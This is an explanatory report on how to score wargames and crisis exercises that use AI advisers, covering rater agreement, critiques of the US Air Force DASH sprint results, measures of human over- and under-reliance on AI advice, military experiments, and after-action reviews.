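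Hiding from the scorers which teams had AI takes effort, because a language model can make a mediocre order read like a careful one. The control team can retype every order in the same format, much as CADET's researchers disguised human and computer plans as each other.

Raters often agree less than they appear to. Suppose two officers judge whether each of 100 plans is viable. Each calls 90 of them viable, and they give the same verdict on 84. But if both had handed out their 90 approvals at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

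κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These officers therefore hardly agree on which plans are bad, although the 84% alone would not show this.

More raters help when their errors are independent. If two raters' scores for the same plans correlate at 0.5, the average of four such raters should correlate at about 0.8 with the average of another four. But four graduates of the same staff college may share a prejudice against an unorthodox plan, and their agreement is then weak evidence of whether the plan would work. Including a rater from another service or country is a simple way to check for shared prejudice.

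### Scoring the process

A process checklist records how the players reached their decision. In the flood exercise, an observer might note whether they compared at least two evacuation plans, added up the seats, told the whole team about the levee and asked what data the AI adviser used. Each item should describe something an observer can see or find in the log. A checklist works without an agreed right answer, and it shows a trainer what to fix. It also shows when a team reached a good plan by guessing.

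But careful people sometimes choose badly, and a checklist is a useful score only if better process leads to better decisions. The best-known evidence from real crises is *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987), which used histories of 19 crises that the United States faced after the Second World War. It counted how many of seven decision-making faults occurred in each crisis, such as overlooking alternatives, searching poorly for information and making no plans for setbacks. Outside experts rated the outcomes. Crises with more faults tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict, with correlations of about 0.6. Because there were only 19 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

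David Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, disputed the finding by re-examining the Cuban missile crisis. Herek and colleagues had treated it as a well-handled crisis with a good result, but Welch found serious faults in the deliberations. They replied that his reassessment contained major errors. The dispute is a problem for anyone who wants to use a checklist, because it shows that scholars can apply the same criteria to one of the best-documented crises in history and disagree about the score.

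The correlation may also arise partly because historians have more evidence of faults when a crisis ended badly. As Baron and Hershey remark, governments seldom set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. A sudden, confusing crisis can also cause both hasty deliberation and a poor result. The study makes it plausible that good process helps, but not that a team with six ticks has decided better than a team with four.

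AI advice can also inflate checklist scores, because a language model can list four alternatives, their risks and a backup plan in seconds. If observers mark only whether the team "considered alternatives", every team with the adviser gets credit, even if nobody read past the first line. Observers should therefore count what the players discussed or checked rather than what appeared on the screen.

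### The US Air Force's DASH sprints

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) shows how hard it can be to interpret a score. In these two-week events in Las Vegas, software developers build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers try the tools in simulated combat. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, combined tools for several tasks.

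| Event | What the tools did | Published speed or quantity | Published quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Identified possible actions | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds per recommendation, 30 times as many options | Accuracy on par with people's |
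| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generated courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's options viable, against 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks | Five or six taskings in the time of one, according to one officer | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and generated courses of action | No figure | No figure |

The organisers had other aims besides measuring decisions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that they wanted to learn what industry could supply quickly and whether their own model of command decisions was valid. A sprint can serve those aims well without being a good test of whether people decide better with AI.

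In DASH 1, battle managers had the tools only in their second scenario, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision time of people working with the tools fell sevenfold. The tripling of valid solutions, however, refers to solutions the software generated. If "on par" means that the software had the same error rate as people, it also produced three times as many wrong answers.

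The DASH 2 figures are harder to reconcile. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude says the software took roughly eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times faster. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Ohlund reports a sixteenfold speed-up, and a battle manager says the work took about ten minutes unaided. Claude also says the software produced ten options to the people's three, far below the official thirtyfold increase. These figures may come from different tasks or different ways of counting, but without definitions a reader can't tell which ones to compare.

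Claude adds that not all the options were viable. For example, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), changing one algorithm would have raised the validity of one tool's recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The 90% is a projection rather than a test result. At 70%, a list of 300 options for one problem would contain 90 invalid ones that an officer would have to avoid.

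Somebody also had to decide which options were valid. At one minute each, rating a single vendor's 6,000 solutions would take 100 hours, so the accuracy figures probably come from a sample or from automatic checks. The published accounts don't explain which method was used.

#### What 97% against 48% means

Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of those that people generated. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain that this standard is essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. The flood adviser's recommendation to evacuate Riverside and Millfield is viable by a similar standard, because the evacuation needs no more than 5,000 seats. A viable plan can still be a poor choice, so viability is only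 a minimum requirement.

Henley doesn't report who rated the options, whether the raters knew which ones came from software, or how many options they rated. The missing count alone makes the 48% hard to interpret. The margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way if raters judged 25 human options, and about 4 points if they judged 500.

Blinding is a particular concern in this series because the battle managers work closely with the developers. DefenseScoop, which watched part of DASH 2, reports that developers often sat next to the battle managers and improved their tools from their comments. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that at MASH the battle managers also served as expert evaluators, with the developers directly behind them. This helps developers fix software quickly, but people who have spent two weeks improving a tool will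 find it hard to grade it impartially with its makers behind them. If DASH 3 used similar evaluators, its scores have the same weakness.

The comparison is also misleading because it sets the best of six company tools against an overall figure for people. Suppose, for illustration, that all six tools have a true rate of 70% viable options, and raters judge 20 options from each. By chance, some tools will score above 70% and others below, and the highest score will average 16.5 out of 20, or about 83%. If the raters judged 200 options from each tool, the highest score would average only about 74%. Selecting the best of six crews would raise the human score in the same way. If each crew had a true rate of 48% and was judged on 20 options, the highest score would average about 62%.

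Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 97%. In the invented example, the chance that any of the six tools gets at least 19 out of 20 is below 5%. The best tool was therefore probably good at producing viable options, but its score still exaggerates its advantage. A buyer can reasonably care about the best tool rather than the average one. For that buyer, the Air Force could test the winner again on new problems and publish the other five scores.

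Ohlund himself raises caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The problems involved space, cyber and naval forces, while most participants had trained for air operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Because the event was unclassified, participants worked with approximations of the data they normally use. They received about 20 pages of documents beforehand and often forgot or misremembered details under pressure.

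The software received the same documents as the battle managers, but the company whose tool reached 97% had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the tool could use. Nobody did the equivalent for the battle managers. A useful extra arm of the experiment would give battle managers the cleaned-up data in a searchable table, without AI recommendations. If their rate rose from 48% to, say, 80%, much of the AI's apparent advantage would be due to tidier data.

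Ohlund answers the complaint about pressure by saying that the organisers wanted a realistic environment, in which operators "have to be stressed". People will have to plan under stress in a war, so it makes sense to test them under stress, comparing those who have the tool with those who don't. But this doesn't justify treating 48% as a general measure of human planning, or comparing it with software output that no stressed person had yet checked or chosen from.

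Weather also complicates the result. In DASH 2, clouds caused the bad recommendation that Claude gave as an example. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney told SIGNAL Media that it was important to include weather in DASH 3. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. It is unclear whether an option that ignored a storm could still be rated viable. If it could, the 97% doesn't account for one of the weaknesses found in DASH 2.

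#### The missing score

None of the published figures measures the quality of the decisions people made with a tool. The Air Force may well have the data, since the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the software on speed, quantity and quality. But the published accuracy figures describe only the software's recommendations. The figure of 97% viable options would be the same whether a battle manager chose an excellent plan from among them or the worst one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people something to build on, so it makes sense to score the finished plan.

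The 2026 events haven't filled this gap. At MASH, an Air Force captain said his team completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the event, reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of the courses of action in the second week. But by then the crews had practised for a week and the developers had improved the tools. Neither speaker gave a measure of quality. Ohlund said analysis was continuing, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

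In July 2026, the organisers added software that measured how crews carried out the process with and without the companies' tools. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that operators and vendors saw these measurements for each trial and got immediate feedback. This helps a company that has two weeks to improve its product, but it also encourages everyone to improve whatever the software measures. Frost said the event demonstrated that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. Lower workload is valuable, but it doesn't ensure that a crew chooses the right plan.

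The Air Force could make the missing comparison with the same kind of exercise. It could ask crews with and without a tool to submit one final plan for each problem, put all the plans in the same format, and have battle managers from outside the event rate them blind. It could then report the average rating for each tool, the number of plans, and how well the raters agreed.

### When experts disagree about what matters

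Ohlund wants future sprints to present problems with no perfect answer, where people must weigh trade-offs. Such problems are common in political crises, and they are harder to score than problems measured by fuel and flying time because experts can agree on all the facts and still prefer different decisions.

Suppose a rival's coastguard seizes a patrol boat near a disputed reef, and the players can either send warships or give up the reef. Everyone agrees that either choice will free the crew, that sending warships will keep the reef but carries a 5% risk of war, and that giving up the reef carries no such risk. The 5% risk is as bad as losing the reef if a war would be twenty times as bad as that loss. An expert who thinks a war would be ten times as bad should therefore favour sending warships, while one who thinks it would be a hundred times as bad should favour giving up the reef. More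 information about the coastguard won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the likely outcomes and differ only on how bad a war would be compared with losing the reef.

All four scoring methods have weaknesses here. Outcome scores will usually favour the warships, because war breaks out in only one game in twenty. A reference solution would reflect its writers' view of what the reef is worth. Average expert ratings depend on who sits on the panel, and a low kappa may reflect disagreement about values rather than careless rating. A checklist can show that players considered the risk of war, but not whether they gave it the right weight.

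Combining separate ratings into one number still requires a choice about how much weight to give each. For the Atlantic Council's *WHAT ARE THE RISKS* (2022), experts rated eleven ways of helping Ukraine, from humanitarian aid to military action inside the country, on effectiveness and escalation. The net rating was a balance between the two average scores, which treats a point of effectiveness as worth a point of escalation. Suppose one option scores 4 for effectiveness and 3 for escalation, and another scores 2 and 1.5. The first has the higher net rating, 1 compared with 0.5. If escalation counts double, the second has the higher rating, −1 compared with −2. Publishing both ratings along with the balance lets readers apply their own weights.

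A designer can make the reef problem easier to score by giving the players a goal. If the president's written instructions are to avoid war even if that means losing territory, sending warships is a worse decision in the game, whatever the players themselves would prefer. The score then measures how well players serve a stated goal, which is much of what officials do, but it doesn't measure whether the goal is wise.

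Without such instructions, the designer can still score anything that doesn't depend on values, such as whether players misjudge the 5% risk or choose a plan that is worse on every count. Sending the warships after giving up the reef would be one such plan. Beyond that, the designer can only report what changed. If 30% of teams send warships without the AI adviser and 55% do so with it, the adviser has made escalation more common. Calling that an improvement or a failure requires a view about how much the reef matters, and the designer should state that view instead of hiding it in a score.

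## Measuring whether players rely on the AI at the right times

Two teams can finish an exercise with the same score after using the AI adviser in opposite ways. Suppose each team makes 100 yes-or-no decisions in a flood exercise, such as whether to evacuate a street. For each decision, the team commits to an answer, sees the AI's answer, and may then change its own.

| Who was right before the team saw the advice | Decisions | Team 1 right at the end | Team 2 right at the end |
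| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both the team and the AI | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Only the team | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 79 |

Either team would have got 70 right by ignoring the AI, 80 by always following it, and 90 by choosing the right answer whenever its own or the AI's was right. Team 1 accepted most of the good corrections, but it also followed the AI into six mistakes that it would not have made alone. Team 2 made only one such mistake but turned down ten good corrections. A trainer should give the two teams different advice, but could not tell this from their scores, which were both 79.

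Team 1's six mistakes are over-reliance (following wrong advice), and Team 2's ten are under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and keeping one's own when the AI is wrong. No real team manages this every time, so researchers need a standard for how much is enough. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a team with advice should do better than either the humans or the AI alone. Both teams fail by that standard, since 79 is less than 80.

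One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. Suppose wrongly following the AI is five times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, perhaps because the AI's errors tend to leave people in danger while the team's own errors tend to waste buses. With that weighting, the harm from reliance errors is 35 for Team 1 (6 × 5 + 5) and 15 for Team 2 (1 × 5 + 10). It would have been 20 for a team that ignored the AI altogether, so Team 1 would have been better off without an adviser.

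The relative harm of the two errors also determines how sure a team should be before it switches to the AI's answer. Let p be the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement. If over-reliance is five times as harmful as under-reliance, the team should switch only when p is greater than 5 × (1 − p), which means above 83%. If the errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. In this example, the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, or 67%. A team that can't tell in which disagreements the AI is more likely to be right should therefore always switch if the errors are equally harmful, and never switch if over-reliance is five times as harmful.

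### Counting agreements and switches

Most researchers begin with simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which would be 79% for both teams here. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for agreement and switching, and for the pair of ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced.

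| Measure | Formula | Team 1 | Team 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI ÷ all decisions | 91% | 81% |
| Switch fraction (switch rate) | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 70% | 37% |
| Relative AI reliance | good corrections accepted ÷ good corrections offered | 75% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | bad corrections resisted ÷ bad corrections offered | 40% | 90% |

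The agreement fraction mostly reflects decisions that the advice didn't change. Each team gave the same answer as the AI in 70 cases before seeing its advice, so a team that never saw the advice would score 70%. The switch fraction excludes those cases, but it counts Team 1's six harmful switches the same as its 15 useful ones.

Many studies measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people end up agreeing with. The AI was wrong 20 times, and Team 1 finished with its wrong answer in 16 of those cases and Team 2 in 11. But each team had made ten of those errors before seeing the advice, so only six of Team 1's errors and one of Team 2's came after it. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the earlier errors because it matters, both ethically and statistically, whether the advice led someone to abandon a correct answer or only matched a wrong answer they already had.

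Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios are useful only as a pair, because a team can get a perfect self-reliance ratio by never switching to the AI's answer, or a perfect AI-reliance ratio by always switching. In their experiment, they asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, first alone and then with software's verdict, and chose the reviews so that the software was wrong about half of them. Participants resisted 72% of the bad corrections and 70% of the good ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two and didn't switch very often. Each ratio is easy to misread separately, and Schemmer and colleagues nonetheless take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

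When the software highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants accepted 39% of good corrections instead of 30%, and 31% of bad ones instead of 28%. This suggests they had become slightly better at telling good corrections from bad, though the rise from 30% to 39% was only borderline statistically significant. Their average rating of how much they trusted the software barely changed (4.40 out of 7, against 4.45 without highlighting), so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the change in behaviour. In a crisis, a player may distrust the adviser and follow it anyway because time is running out.

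Estimating the ratios also takes a lot of data. Team 1's 40% comes from ten cases, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A team that issues one order per session provides at most one disagreement each time, so the designer has to pool many teams to estimate the ratios.

### Estimates instead of yes or no

For numbers, such as how many people need a bus, researchers often calculate the weight on advice:

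weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A player who first estimates 1,000, sees the AI's estimate of 2,000 and settles on 1,500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the player ignored the AI, and 1 means the player adopted its estimate.

The best weight to give the AI's estimate depends on how accurate the player and the AI usually are. If neither tends to estimate too high or too low and their errors are independent, the best weight is H² / (H² + A²), where H is the typical size of the player's errors and A is that of the AI's. If the player is typically off by 400 people and the AI by 200, the best weight is 0.8, so a player who averages the two estimates equally is relying on the AI too little.

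An average weight can hide differences between players. Ten players who all split the difference average 0.5, and so do five who ignore the AI and five who copy it. The formula also gives meaningless results when the player's first estimate is close to the AI's. If a player starts at 1,000, sees the AI's estimate of 1,010 and settles on 1,050 after remembering a nursing home, the weight is 5. Designers should therefore report the spread of the weights and decide in advance how to treat cases where the estimates are close.

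### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the ability to recognise good advice from the general willingness to take it. Here the hit rate is the share of good corrections that a team accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of bad ones. The theory combines them into two numbers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

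c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67. A d′ of 0 means a team can't tell good corrections from bad ones. A negative c means the team switches readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to switch.

Team 1 has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 60%, which gives a d′ of 0.42 and a c of −0.46. Team 2's rates of 50% and 10% give a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0.64. Team 2 is much better at recognising good advice, but its reluctance to switch cancels out the advantage.

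If we make the theory's usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, Team 2 could get about 83 decisions right just by switching to the AI's advice more readily. Team 1 could get only about 80, by accepting nearly all of the advice. If over-reliance does five times as much harm as under-reliance, Team 2 is already almost exactly as cautious as it should be, and Team 1 should hardly ever switch.

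Guo, Wu and colleagues make a similar division in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, but measure it in points lost. Their baseline is the score of the better simple policy, either always following the AI or never following it, which is 80 here. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who picks the better answer each time, which is 90. The difference of 10, written Δ, is the most that combining the two sources can add.

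They then calculate what an ideal decision-maker would score if it had to switch exactly as often as the real team did:

reliance loss = (benchmark − ideal score at the team's switch rate) / Δ

discrimination loss = (ideal score at the team's switch rate − team's actual score) / Δ

Team 1 switched 21 times. An ideal decision-maker switching 21 times would accept all 20 good corrections and one bad one, and get 89 right. Team 1's reliance loss is therefore 0.1 and its discrimination loss is 1.0, because it switched about as often as it should have but in the wrong cases. Team 2 switched 11 times. An ideal decision-maker would have used all 11 switches on good corrections and got 81 right. Team 2's reliance loss is therefore 0.9 and its discrimination loss is 0.2, because it mostly chose the right cases but switched too rarely.

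This changes how one reads earlier experiments. In one that used questions from the American law school admission test, the researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that over-reliance had reduced people's performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's answer to the wrong questions, so a warning to trust it less would hardly have helped. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. Training the participants could therefore not have helped much.

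The benchmark can be unfair because a score of 90 assumes that the team could have worked out who was right in all 30 disagreements. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a street is near the levee. The street is near the levee in 12 of the disagreements, and the AI is right in 4 of those. It is right in 16 of the other 18. The best possible rule is to keep one's own answer near the levee and follow the AI elsewhere, which gives 84 correct answers (60 + 8 + 16). Guo and colleagues deal with this by also calculating a stricter benchmark, for which they group similar cases and check that the groups predict new data. Designers can justify the benchmark more simply by planting errors that players can catch.

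Wargames rarely produce simple yes-or-no answers. A flood team might accept the AI's choice of districts, change the route and ignore the timetable. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no single right answer, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for it. Evaluators can split a recommendation into parts and score each part against the reference solution, while taking into account that the parts depend on one another.

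All measures that count how often players switch answers require players to answer once before they see the AI's advice. Without that first answer, the designer can only compare results between groups. In Bono's phishing trial, the AI agent's false clearance misled a net 29 in every 100 analysts, but there is no way to tell which ones.

### Why teams often do worse than the AI alone

The two flood teams did better than humans alone and slightly worse than the AI alone, which is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of the humans or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two when that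 was the AI, and to do better when it was the humans. They also did worse in decision tasks than in tasks such as writing.

The worked example shows why a team struggles to keep up with a strong adviser. Suppose an upgrade makes the AI right in 92 cases instead of 80, while the teams alone still get 70. Now both are right in 66 cases, only the AI in 26, only the team in 4 and neither in 4. If Team 1 still accepts 75% of good corrections and resists 40% of bad ones, it gets 87 right, which is 8 more than before but 5 below the AI instead of 1. Team 2, if its habits are also unchanged, gets only 83. Rejecting advice now leads to more errors because much more of the advice is good.

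Most of the software in the 106 experiments is now old, so their averages don't predict how people will perform with current AI advisers. But the pattern also appears in later work, such as the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), where people with advice were much less accurate than the simulated system.

Researchers have had mixed success in getting people to rely on AI at the right times. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven interventions had a positive effect, five had a negative effect and six had no clear effect. Making people think before they saw the answer tended to help, as did a second opinion, but showing the AI's uncertainty did not. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results are weak evidence about experienced crisis managers.

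For a county that won't let software order an evacuation, comparing AI-advised teams with humans alone matters more than comparing them with the AI alone. A team whose score rises from 70 to 79 with AI advice has benefited even if the AI alone would have scored 80. The comparison with the AI shows how much more the county could gain by teaching officials when to follow the AI's advice.

### West Point cadets and the public

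Studies of military personnel more closely resemble crisis exercises. *What is Human in Judgment*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, is a timed survey experiment. The 236 West Point cadets had ten or seven seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from what the survey described as an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university.

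In the easier half of the task, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the figures were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to them.

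Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, and the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. Somebody who can't tell the planes apart loses little by following the advice. The adjusted figures take practice scores into account, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. The public sample also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

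The study's finding on algorithm aversion is much less reliable. The study reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of the 516 trials (44%), far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the advice was right in only about half of the trials, or roughly 258. For that count to be right, cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of the correct advice, even though most could identify the planes unaided and would usually have agreed with it. The 229 almost certainly includes many trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, with no answer to switch, so it can't show that under-reliance was the bigger problem.

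### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, compared sources of advice in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes this work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The study found algorithm aversion, in that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the replica system. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. None of these accounts mentions a deadline, so the findings are best read as evidence about unhurried judgement.

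The result is good evidence that these participants trusted the software less than people, but weaker evidence that they trusted it too little, because approval rates alone don't show whether the strikes were justified. Suppose participants approve 60 of 100 strikes when officers recommend them and 50 of the same 100 when software does. If only 45 are justified, the group with the software may be making better decisions while still approving some bad strikes. To calculate the two reliance ratios, the researchers would need an agreed answer on whether each strike was justified, and each participant's view before receiving the advice. Shereshevsky rightly stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations, and that claims of automation bias in targeting have often lacked empirical evidence.

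### Australian cadets and labels on a screen

The Australian experiments came closest to a simulation. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each officer watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could click a mouse to shoot at any point before the clip ended. Some clips had correct labels like those from image-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and others had none. The right decision was to shoot only at somebody who showed hostile intent.

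In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference. They conclude that vision AI has no significant influence in fairly simple situations where people feel confident in what they see.

But confident trainees can still be wrong. In the first set of clips, a person came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates for the higher-resolution footage imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time for rifles but only about 29% of the time for cameras. If so, they shot most of the people carrying cameras, and a correct label could have prevented many serious mistakes. In the second set, they decided correctly about 95% of the time, so labels could have prevented few mistakes.

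The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. If trainees would otherwise decide correctly 70% of the time, the estimates for the first set are consistent with correct labels changing that figure to anywhere from about 61% to 78%. The published model gives one average effect for the labels across rifles and cameras, which could hide a benefit that exists only for cameras. Because every clip ran for about the same time, the experiment can't show whether trainees would have used the labels more under more time pressure.

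### Why the results differ

These studies differ most obviously in how much of the evidence the players could see for themselves. The Australian trainees could see the person with the camera directly, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer their own senses to second-hand information. The researchers had also told the trainees that the labels might be wrong. The West Point cadets could check the easier pictures against a guide. Officials in a county operations centre can't see the river and depend on gauges, phone calls and software, so they may rely on an AI adviser much more than the Australians did.

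Explanations matter partly because they can supply this missing evidence. The extra detail in the Israeli study may have let participants judge the target for themselves instead of trusting the system. But an explanation can also persuade people without informing them, and Raees and Papangelis note that explanations have often led to over-reliance. A flood team can check a statement like "The gauge at the bridge rose 40 centimetres in an hour", while "high flood risk based on multiple factors" sounds competent but gives them nothing specific to check. Designers can tell the two effects apart by attaching explanations to both good advice and planted errors. A useful explanation should raise acceptance of the good advice more than acceptance of the errors.

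High stakes can make people seem averse to AI advice even when they weigh the odds sensibly. Suppose participants believe that intelligence officers are right 90% of the time and the software 80%. If a wrongful strike is no worse than a missed one, participants should approve any recommendation that is more than 50% likely to be right, so they should accept both sources. If a wrongful strike is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 83% and only the officers meet it. This would produce the Israeli pattern, with a wider gap when more civilians are at risk. Whether it is a mistake depends on how accurate the software is. The West Point cadets, by contrast, risked nothing by following bad advice, since they earned a small amount of course credit just for completing the survey. No participant in any of these studies faced the flow of real targets that reportedly accompanied rapid approvals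 in actual operations.

Fear of blame could make people more or less willing to follow the AI. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because doing so lets them feel less responsible if things go wrong. But an officer may expect harsher criticism for trusting a computer than for trusting a colleague. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so an officer would risk less blame by rejecting an AI's advice to strike than by accepting it. For the same reason, officials facing a flood might reject advice to evacuate and accept advice to wait. None of the three military studies set out to vary who would take the blame. A designer could do so by telling half the teams that a named player will have to justify each order in the review, and the other half that only the team as a whole will be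 reviewed.

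## After-action review: reconstructing why a decision was made

Reliance scores can show that a flood team followed the AI adviser's bad advice six times, but not why. The players may have misread a map, deferred to their boss or assumed that the software had data on the levee, and a trainer would address each problem differently. Designers usually look for the reason in the after-action review, once play has ended.

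An after-action review can both teach the players and produce evidence about their decisions. These two purposes have different origins. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing for radiologists, the US Army developed the method in the 1970s from two older practices. During the Second World War, Army historians interviewed soldiers straight after battle to document what had happened. Senior officers also lectured units on their performance, usually in a negative tone, which the Army came to see as counterproductive. In the new format, the leader asked open questions so that soldiers could "discover for themselves what happened".

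Teaching can conflict with gathering evidence. A trainer may begin the flood review by announcing that the levee broke, so that players remember why they need to pass on phone calls. A researcher would want every player's account before anyone hears about the levee, since the news may change what they remember thinking. Organisers who want both should collect individual accounts before the group discussion.

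### Running the discussion

QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, describes a common order for these reviews. The group covers the purpose and ground rules, what it expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what it could improve and how, then sums up the main points. In the flood review, the players would first say that they had expected the adviser to account for every threat. They would then establish that the engineer phoned at minute 15 and that most of them heard about it at minute 31, and only then discuss how to handle calls next time.

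An outside expert, the team's leader or the whole team can run the review. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, assigns the job to the team leader, who asks questions, recaps the key events and avoids blaming individuals. That may work well for teaching, but an outsider is safer when the review is meant to provide evidence, because it also has to explain the leader's own decisions.

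Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, count a discussion as a debrief only if participants take an active part and it aims to improve rather than punish, covers a specific event, and draws on more than one source of information. Ruling out punishment matters for evidence as well as for learning, because people who expect a bad rating become defensive and share less. An officer whose promotion depends on the review has a reason to leave out the moment when he stopped checking the AI's figures.

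### Reviews improve performance

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. They describe the first figure as a 25% improvement, meaning that the average person or team with a debrief would do better than about 75% of those without one, instead of 50%. The 25% refers to this difference in rank, not to a rise in scores. Many of the studies lacked random assignment.

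A later and larger analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. After-action reviews had an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations across outcomes that, according to QIC-WD's summary, included attitudes, knowledge and task performance.

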